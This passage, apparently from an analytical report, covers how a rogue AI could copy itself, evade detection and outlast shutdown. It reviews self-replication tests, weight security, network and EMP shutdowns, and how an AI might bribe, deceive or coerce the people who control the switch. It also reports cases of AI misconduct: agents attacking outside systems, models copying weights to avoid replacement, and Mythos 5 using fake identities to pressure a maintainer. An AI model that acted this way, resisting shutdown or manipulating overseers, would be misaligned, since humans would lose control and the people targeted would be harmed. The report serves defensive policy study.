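GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, shows that these figures are realistic. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than 1 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At two bytes per parameter, the file would be about 1.5 TB. That would nearly fill the server's memory, leaving too little for much work, so an operator would need a second server or a version compressed to one byte per parameter. The table's figures apply only if the link carries nothing else.

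| Link speed | 1 TB | 1.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 33 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 days |

One copy of a model can do many jobs at once, because each time the chips read its weights from memory, they can produce a token (a word or piece of a word) for many jobs together. If one server could run 50 agents at a useful speed, 50,000 agents would need 1,000 servers with 8,000 chips in total. At 10.2 kW each, the figure for a server with older H100 chips, the servers would draw about 10 MW. That is only about 1% of the power of the computing hardware at New Carlisle, but it would be a conspicuous load for an undeclared site. Although a single copy could be hidden in one cabinet, a large population of copies would have to be spread over many sites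 or risk being noticed.

### What tests of self-copying have found

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. Besides the weights, the replica needs the software around the model and a suitable environment to run in.

AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure the separate skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 describes tasks such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud company. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were better at obtaining money and compute than at installing themselves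 on the machines and keeping access to them.

These tasks were simplified, and AISI thought that 2025 models would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in reality, or that it would try. Scoring each skill separately also doesn't show how likely a model is to complete every stage. The chances multiply, as with the steps of a shutdown, so a model with a 60% chance at each of four stages would have only about a 13% chance of completing them all.

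In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told agents to break into a second machine and set up a working model there, and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Release | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | Its own | 33% |
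| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen's | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen's | 33% |

The rates exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs. Counting those refusals, it succeeded in only about 7% of its runs. The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which stayed on their developers' servers, so the researchers had them install Qwen's instead. The results for these models therefore measure how well they can set up a copy, but not whether they could get their own weights off those servers.

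The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada. With no further human help, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. At that rate, the hypothetical 21-hour shutdown would leave time for 23 such steps. However, the researchers had supplied all the machines, each with a suitable chip, and each target had one easily exploited security flaw and no other defences.

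Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he also argues that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new copy would attract attention. AISI's experience in July 2026 gives this some support. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes the discovery that agents had attacked outsiders to its security team, which noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. But many organisations watch their networks less closely, and some of Claude's victims had not noticed its break-ins.

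### Spreading without data centres

In October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether a model could spread among household devices. Its researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters across fifteen television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so an answer of 500 tokens would take more than 20 minutes. A smaller model got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware.

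Only GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated devices in four out of five trials, but it was far too large to run on them, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. Tom's Hardware points out that models small enough to fit on cheap devices can't reliably complete the process. The experiment also left out most of the difficulty of breaking into devices.

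Anthropic expects this gap to close, and projected that small models could copy themselves unaided by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* describes the date as a rough projection and quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, says he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey, who studies malicious software at Georgia Tech, also expects self-replicating models, but doubts that Anthropic has shown what form they will take.

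One of Anthropic's results suggests that failed attempts could help later ones. When copies of a small model passed notes to their successors, the success rate for setting up the software rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later generations, according to Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report. The weights did not change, so the improvement came from the notes.

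### Whether models try to copy themselves

Air and colleagues instructed their agents to replicate, so they measured whether the agents could do it, not whether they were inclined to. They cite two earlier experiments that bear on inclination. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them control of a group of machines. In the other, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developers would replace them.

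Both experiments gave the models an unusual opportunity and a reason to use it. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic said Claude had not copied itself out in any of the three incidents the company disclosed in July 2026. O'Reilly said in May that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet used a language model to spread copies of itself outside a test.

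An AI system could copy itself to other computers without any drive to survive, because a person could order it to. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School describes the result of Air and colleagues as "more a worm with a planner attached". Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, and criminals have used them for decades.

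### How dangerous an escaped copy would be

In 2024, METR described "rogue replication" as a threat of its own, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. The worry is that an escaped copy could pay its own way. Suppose it rents a server with eight chips at $3 per chip per hour. It then needs

8 × $3 × 24 = $576 a day.

If the server runs 50 agents, each can cover its share of the cost by earning less than $12 a day, through honest online work or fraud. If the agents earn twice their costs and spend everything on more servers, the number of servers doubles daily, from one to 1,024 in ten days.

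Such growth would soon meet obstacles. Those 1,024 servers would cost about $590,000 a day, and the agents would have to find enough customers or victims to pay for them. Cloud companies could refuse service, and banks could freeze accounts. Even if the operation reached that size, it would use only about 0.03% as much power as the world's AI compute. Defenders could run equally good or newer models on thousands of times as many chips.

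The balance might shift further against the escaped copies over time. They would lack the compute to train a better model, while legitimate developers would keep improving theirs. Once sellers of new chips knew about the danger, they could vet buyers more carefully. An escaped system might survive for years without ever controlling more than a small fraction of the world's compute.

This is a good argument that self-copying alone does not lead to a takeover, but a small share of compute does not guarantee that the harm is small. Anthropic used the example of Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) of more than two million machines. It estimated that a network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model, one for every fifteen devices, but that their combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 H100 chips, or five servers. Mirai, an older botnet of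 household devices, used no AI, yet in 2016 it disrupted Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and other services across parts of the United States and Europe.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the possible damage from a swarm of self-copying models at hundreds of billions of dollars, according to iXBT's *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian technology report. Bailey, who is less alarmed, thinks AI would take over work that human attackers already do, such as adapting software to each new kind of device. He thinks this would make attacks cheaper but not fundamentally different. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each one.

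Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade and one of the researchers behind the May test, warns that the world is rapidly approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", since it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Even with far more compute, defenders would have to find every copy, because the system would survive if they missed one. His argument depends on a capable model finding enough machines with suitable chips, which no test has yet shown in real conditions. If the copies could also design weapons or steal better models, their small share of compute would be much less reassuring.

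Some AI companies now give self-replication less weight in their safety rules than they once did. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic initially treated it as a reason to require stricter safeguards but no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category that cannot delay or block a model's release. A developer can reasonably think that self-replication is a limited danger by itself, but it matters more than most abilities for an off switch, because a model that has copied itself to other computers can keep running after the original is shut down.

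### Guarding the weights

Physical control is most reliable while the weights remain in buildings that the developer or its cloud companies can shut down. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND set out five levels of security for them, according to the attackers that each level should be able to stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Skilled individuals who take opportunities as they find them.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
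4. The standard operations of leading state hacking organisations.
5. The top-priority operations of the most capable states.

RAND wrote these levels with human attackers in mind, but an agent working inside an AI company is much like a human insider. It already has accounts and permissions, and may know where the company stores things. The break-in by OpenAI's own agents made it obvious that protecting weights only from outsiders is not enough.

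The size of the weights helps defenders. A large model takes up a terabyte, compared with a few kilobytes for a page of text. If a developer limited outgoing data from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, a thief would need about nine days to remove 1 TB, which would give monitors time to notice. But developers regularly send weights to new data centres, and each of those sites must also be guarded. The limit also wouldn't stop someone from physically removing a drive that holds the weights.

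*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates the readiness of weight security as medium, which means that real-world use would take significant effort. It warns that if weights spread widely, controlling the models might become impossible.

### Finding a copy that has got out

When a rogue system rents machines, the cloud company has an account, a payment method and a list of the customer's servers, so it can stop them quickly if somebody identifies the customer. Identity checks make such accounts harder to open and link them to a person whom investigators can question. These checks are not a complete barrier, since RepliBench includes passing similar ones and models did best at the early stages. A person could also open an account for the system, knowingly or not.

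Hijacked machines are harder to trace because their owners don't know that a copy is running on them. Investigators would have to look for side effects, such as large data transfers, unexplained connections or chips that are busy when they should be idle. A captured copy's logs and accounts may point to other copies, though a system that expected this could falsify the logs.

How much hardware a copy needs affects how easily people can find it. A trillion-parameter model needs at least one powerful server, which its owner often watches closely. A small model on household devices could be almost anywhere, but it would be much weaker and spread much more slowly. According to Volný, one small model in Anthropic's experiments took between 28 and 51 hours to set up the software, and a larger one took between 71 and 150 hours.

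Finding most of the copies may not be enough. iXBT reports that defenders removed 92% of Mirai in 14 days. Removing the same share from two million infected devices would leave 160,000, enough to run more than 10,000 copies at fifteen devices each. A copy that isn't running is even harder to find, because it is only a stored file that uses no computing power and sends no traffic. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that authorities should eliminate dormant copies before lifting emergency measures.

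### Models that anyone can download

Nobody has to steal an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. AISI explains that users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any software that monitors it. The developer cannot repair flaws it discovers later in copies it does not host. It can withdraw the file from its website, but people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies.

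This matters more because open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In December 2025, AISI cited outside data that put the gap at four to eight months, and said it had narrowed over the previous two years.

The gap between closed and open models may be wider or narrower for a particular skill. In the self-copying test by Air and colleagues, the small Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4 and needed only one chip. An ability that first appears in a closed model may therefore appear within months in a publicly available model that runs on hardware a small business could afford.

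The delay is still useful. AISI calls it an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know that an ability exists but most attackers cannot yet use it. Defenders could use this time to fix insecure devices or tighten the checks on people who rent compute. Four to eight months is little time for this work, and defenders have even less if nobody notices the ability when the closed model first appears.

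Governments could also stop developers from releasing weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* finds no technical obstacle to limiting open release, or to giving only selected users access to a dangerous model. Open-weight models let people study, adapt and run AI without depending on a few companies, and such limits would reduce that benefit. The limits would also have to cover developers in several countries, since both Chinese and American companies release open-weight models.

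Once people have downloaded a model, no one can shut down all the copies from one place. Most of those copies will never do harm, and a large model is of little use without a powerful server. But if the model later proved dangerous, people would have to stop it on each machine separately, or cut off hardware and networks that many others were using.

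## Shutting down networks and whole regions

Shutting down buildings one at a time would be too slow against a rogue AI with copies running on thousands of unidentified machines. Governments might instead try to disable the networks, electricity or electronics of whole regions. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer examines three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with nuclear explosions high above the ground, and releasing AI tools to fight the rogue system.

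Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that officials already know it threatens an imminent catastrophe. Even leaving aside the difficulty of noticing the danger, he doubts that any of the three measures would work reliably.

### Disconnecting the internet

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of an AI to spread and coordinate, though the machines running them would keep working. The internet cannot be switched off from one place, so Vermeer considers interfering with its routing, domain names and physical connections.

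The internet consists of many separate networks, whose operators announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. Routers use these announcements to choose a path for data. If the companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew their announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at the same time, although most are probably based abroad. Automatic monitoring might also reverse the change. The shutdown would also fail if the AI could set up fast routes through smaller networks, which Vermeer thinks a highly capable system might do easily.

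Domain names may be an easier target. The domain name system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine of them are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But these servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers store recent answers, so most lookups would fail only about a day after a shutdown. In the self-copying test of May 2026, a small model needed less than three hours to reach three more countries. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and stop using names. People rely on names much more, so losing them might hamper the defenders more than the AI.

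Cutting the physical connections would be more robust but much harder. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Disconnecting them all would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous international agreement. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. However, satellites, connections within countries and the private networks of large companies would still work.

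Gruetzemacher points out that even a partial network shutdown can be useful, although the AI would probably keep spreading. Its usefulness depends on how much data the AI needs to send. Slowing a connection from 10 gigabits to 10 megabits per second would lengthen the transfer of a 1 TB model from 13 minutes to nine days, but a 10-kilobyte message would still arrive in about a hundredth of a second. A slow internet could therefore slow the spread of large models without preventing existing copies from coordinating.

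None of these methods would remove the AI from machines it already occupied. People would have to do that separately, without the internet to organise the work.

### When people lose more than the AI

A network shutdown slows both the AI and the people trying to stop it, who use networks to trace copies, consult each other and send orders. In the invented example, people needed 21 hours to stop an AI that could establish itself elsewhere in 10. If a partial shutdown tripled the AI's time to 30 hours and left the people's time unchanged, they would stop it in time. If the shutdown also doubled their time to 42 hours, they would still be too late.

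Cutting off a whole region's electricity would leave homes and shops without power at once, while data centres with 72 hours of diesel could be among the last places to stop. Gruetzemacher expects that a widespread shutdown of power and production would harm billions of people by disrupting their medical care, food and water.

He argues that the harm a measure causes should be roughly in proportion to the harm of the incident. In terms of probabilities, a drastic measure is worth taking only if

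chance that the threat is real × chance that the measure stops it × harm prevented > harm caused by the measure.

Suppose a blackout would do a tenth as much harm as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. It would do more good than harm on average only if it had more than a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If officials were 80% sure of the threat and the blackout had a 50% chance of stopping it, the overall chance would be 40%. If they were 30% sure and the blackout had a 20% chance of stopping it, the overall chance would be 6%, which is too low. In either case, a less harmful measure with the same chance of success would be better.

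### Nuclear explosions above the atmosphere

A nuclear weapon that explodes at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates voltages in wires and circuits. The pulse has a fast component that can destroy electronics and a slower one that can damage long power lines. Vermeer considers using the fast component to disable the hardware a rogue AI runs on.

At its strongest, the pulse would produce a field of about 50,000 volts per metre. In a conductor 1 cm long, this would create

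50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V,

which could permanently damage small components. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field tenfold, which would lower the voltage to about 50 V. Concrete and brick also provide some protection, and many modern devices have built-in protection against static electricity. Large data centres may be especially well shielded, so the chips that matter most could survive while the power grid around them failed. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would really do without setting one off.

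One explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would experience only a weak field. Fields above three quarters of the maximum would cover about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. A more powerful weapon would hardly raise the maximum, and a higher explosion would spread the pulse more thinly. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong fields would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take

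150 million km² × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 detonations.

The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover between them. An AI that survived the early ones might use the intervals to move.

Other nuclear powers could respond with their own weapons. Vermeer warns that the attack would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and it would cripple other countries' infrastructure even if they understood its purpose. A government could explain its intentions beforehand, but its rivals might not believe it, especially if an AI could forge messages.

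An electromagnetic pulse is most tempting when nobody knows where the AI is running, because officials who could identify the sites could cut the power there instead. But an attack without known locations would also take the most warheads. Vermeer adds that the pulse would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups might recover, while people would have lost the computers, communications and electricity they needed to stop it.

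### Sending AI against AI

Another option is to release AI tools onto the computers where a rogue AI has spread. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up processing time, leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would need advanced hacking skills. Vermeer thinks it is reasonable to assume they could have them, since a rogue AI that had spread so far would presumably have such skills already.

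Digital vermin would have to adapt quickly enough to survive the rogue AI's attempts to remove them. Ideally they would have a kill switch so that people could remove them after the crisis, but the AI might find the switch and use it to shut the vermin down.

A hunter/killer AI would have to be capable enough to defeat the rogue AI and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects these requirements may conflict, because the restrictions that kept it safe could also make it lose. The break-ins during tests in 2026 make this a practical worry, especially because a hunter/killer AI would have permission to attack outside systems.

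The hunter would have the advantage of running on whole data centres, while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more likely to work than the other measures, though they remain highly speculative. The hunter would lose its advantage if people had already cut the networks it needed to reach its targets or destroyed its chips with a pulse, so the order of the measures matters. In Vermeer's example, people would release AI tools first, then shut down the internet to limit further spread, and use a pulse only as a last resort.

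Gruetzemacher would instead contain the AI first, because hunting for copies takes longer than cutting off networks or power. He sees AI tools as more useful for removing whatever is left afterwards. Containing the AI first would be safer if these tools worked slowly, but people would have to keep some connections open for them.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

Armed forces can also attack data centres directly. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed damage at all three sites. The strikes were the first military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data centre, according to Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*.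 They damaged buildings and power equipment, and firefighting water caused further damage.

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones, which are separate groups of data centres up to 100 km apart. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in the Emirates went offline and that computing, storage and database services failed. The third zone kept operating normally, although The Nation Thailand reports that some of its services were indirectly affected.

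The damage stayed local. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) contrasts the strikes with earlier software faults at Amazon, which caused outages around the world. Amazon told customers to move to other regions, and most did.

Some customers permanently lost data stored at the damaged sites. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an April disruption to a second zone in Bahrain took that whole region offline. In September, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. The damage in Bahrain was more than its backup arrangements could withstand.

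Military force can therefore put a cloud region out of action for months. But an AI with copies or accounts elsewhere could have moved, as Amazon's customers did. Bombing a site, unlike cutting its power, could also destroy logs that would lead investigators to other copies, and nobody can undo it if the warning turns out to be false.

### Threatening sabotage to deter rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the vulnerability of data centres to prevent dangerous AI from being built. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the world through superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start by spying on the developers and secretly degrading the AI's training. If that failed,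 they could openly use cyberattacks against the data centre's cooling or power, and eventually bomb the data centre.

Building data centres underground would give limited protection. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They add that insiders or hackers could still sabotage the project. They want large AI data centres to be far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. They also favour inspections, which could show that a site was only serving ordinary users.

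A threat of this kind requires states to recognise when a rival has gone too far. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line is close to the last point at which anyone could react, and that a rival could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress.

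MIRI also expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them. Even Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed progress. MIRI would prefer to draw the line earlier, at something easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres.

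Better defences could make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers became very good at resisting cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which could lead to nuclear war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because a country may still be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack but might not be able to after losing a race to superintelligence.

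Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM depends on acting before a rival succeeds, not on retaliating afterwards. They say most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They also think vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has taken the grid down.

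The Gulf strikes partly support both sides, confirming that data centres are hard to defend but also that the rest of a company's cloud can keep working after some are destroyed. Training a frontier model would be easier to disrupt than Amazon's ordinary services were, because few other sites have enough power to take over the work. Sabotage could therefore delay training a dangerous model, but would be much less effective against a finished model that had already spread. The threat of sabotage works only on governments that can still stop their own projects.

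Some of Vermeer's colleagues at RAND favour less threatening approaches. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that rival states rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### Preparing before a crisis

Since none of the three worldwide measures looks dependable, Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis is essential. He also wants governments to plan together in advance. His options are so drastic partly because he assumed that the United States would have to act alone, with no time to consult anyone. If countries had already agreed on a plan, each could quickly shut down networks and data centres on its own territory, which would probably work better and do less damage than a single worldwide action. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that rehearsed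 part of such a crisis, using a scenario in which rogue agents launch a global cyberattack.

Vermeer is more hopeful about safeguards that people build beforehand. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* relies on the same kind of physical limits as Gruetzemacher's proposals for robots and power plants.

Some preparations could begin now. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to intervene. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings become unsafe. An AI circuit breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker fails. For widespread power cuts, Gruetzemacher generally prefers that a person decide, because a false alarm would do so much damage.

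He also wants governments to prepare society to survive a shutdown, starting with food supplies, then medicines and electricity. These preparations would make a shutdown less harmful, so leaders could justify one on weaker evidence and might order it sooner. They could also discourage an AI system from attempting a takeover, since the threat to cut off its infrastructure would be more believable.

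*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends reducing the risk of conflict between states by making the AI industry more resilient. Spare data centres and better-protected power supplies would help AI services survive an enemy attack, but they would also make a rogue AI harder to shut down. Food stocks and hospital generators protect people without that drawback.

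## How an AI could influence the people who control the switch

Every off switch, from a circuit breaker to a worldwide network shutdown, needs somebody to give an order and usually somebody else to carry it out. An AI system that cannot get past a lock may still be able to influence the person who holds the key. Colgan and colleagues mention persuasion, deception and coercion. A system with money could also pay people, and people may become attached to a system even if it has asked them for nothing.

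| Who | What they control | How an AI system might influence them |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians and guards | The breaker, the door and the restart | Forged orders, bribes, threats to reveal a secret |
| Executives | Whether to stop a profitable system | Reassuring reports, warnings about lost income, blackmail |
| Officials | Emergency orders | Misleading technical advice, messages that seem to come from voters |
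| Judges | Court orders for or against a shutdown | Fabricated evidence |
| The public | Votes, subscriptions and protests | Friendship, dependence, mass messaging |

The system would only have to persuade people temporarily. In the invented example of a 21-hour shutdown, it needed three days to establish itself elsewhere, so persuading the executives to wait another 51 hours would be enough.

### The AI-box experiments

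In 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued with people who thought they could safely isolate an advanced AI and communicate with it only through a text terminal. He believed the AI would persuade them to release it. Some replied that nothing it said could change their minds, so he offered to play the AI himself.

One person plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, the only one who can release it. They talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. The AI player may lie, flatter and threaten within the story but may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release words does not count. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. Afterwards they reveal only the result, unless both agree to say more.

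Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, promising to pay them $10 and $20 respectively if they kept him in. According to *AI-Box Experiment*, the AI player won three of five games in all. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2008 essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* that he won the first two, then accepted offers from people who would pay him thousands of dollars if he got out. He won one of those games, lost two and stopped playing.

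Three wins in five games are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Other people's results are also mixed. Tuxedage reports two victories in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, while *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a defeated gatekeeper's account. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, forbidding tests and leaving to check with imaginary colleagues. The AI in the game never got out, but it did gain access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, which might be enough for a real system's purposes.

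The transcripts are secret, so nobody else can judge whether the winning arguments would work on a real guard. A commenter in *About the AI box experiment* refused to believe anything about the chats without seeing them, and another replied that even a published log could be fake. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players were also volunteers, mostly from a small community that enjoys such arguments. People are also more likely to write up a surprising win than a dull loss.

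Some of the game's rules favour the AI player. A gatekeeper cannot walk away or ask a real friend for advice, and has to accept the AI player's word about the result of any test. Releasing an imaginary AI also does no harm. But a real system could have months instead of two hours, could approach many people, and could use the bribes and tricks that the game forbids. The games show that some people who feel sure they would refuse can change their minds in an evening, but we can't infer from them how often a trained guard would do so.

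### What persuasion studies measure

Controlled experiments have much larger samples. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4, a model from 2023. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81% higher than with a human opponent, and GPT-4 was more persuasive than a person 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without the facts, it had no clear advantage.

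*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive, while tailoring messages to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive combination moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, or 26 points among those who initially disagreed. It worked mainly by making many factual claims, roughly 30% of which were inaccurate. An official who relies on an AI system for technical advice could be persuaded in this way without noticing.

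Firm commitments are harder to shift. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues had a model argue for Kamala Harris in conversations with likely Trump voters. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025) reports that the voters moved about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) measured how persuasion affects choices with money at stake, not just opinions. In the study, 1,242 people took part in a quiz that paid for correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got quiz takers to choose the answer it argued for about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for people who earned a bonus for succeeding. It also did better than the human persuaders when arguing for wrong answers.

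None of these participants had to break a rule. A guard who lets someone restart a forbidden machine risks dismissal or prison, has been told to expect such requests, and can ask a colleague. A shift of 16 points in a survey therefore doesn't mean that 16% of guards would give in. On the other hand, a system that needed only one accomplice could try many people. If each of 100 employees had a 1% chance of giving in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be

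1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A well-known experiment on rule-breaking at work suggests that false authority may be more dangerous than clever argument. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger telephone 22 hospital nurses, claim to be a doctor, and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Obeying would break several hospital rules, but 21 of the nurses were about to give the drug when an observer stopped them. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson repeated the test with a familiar drug and let the nurses consult each other, and only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. A technician who receives a convincing forged order from the chief executive is in much the same position as Hofling's nurses, unless the technician can consult someone else.

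### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

In July 2026, during a hacking challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI system pressured a real person whose approval it needed. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cybersecurity safeguards off. It found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of these actions to Claude Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs.

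In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Every change needs approval from a maintainer, the person who looks after the code. Mythos 5 researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent then used another false account to try to discredit him. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. The attempt failed because someone examined the code instead of relying on what the accounts claimed about it. AISI still thought the margin was narrow in several of its cases, because human vigilance had stopped the agents where no technical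 barrier would have.

Mythos 5 was trying to finish a difficult task, and a person was in the way. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and it was not trying to avoid being shut down. AISI says that in some runs, mistakes in the instructions had made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, although agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. A system could likewise treat a person about to switch it off as an obstacle to its task.

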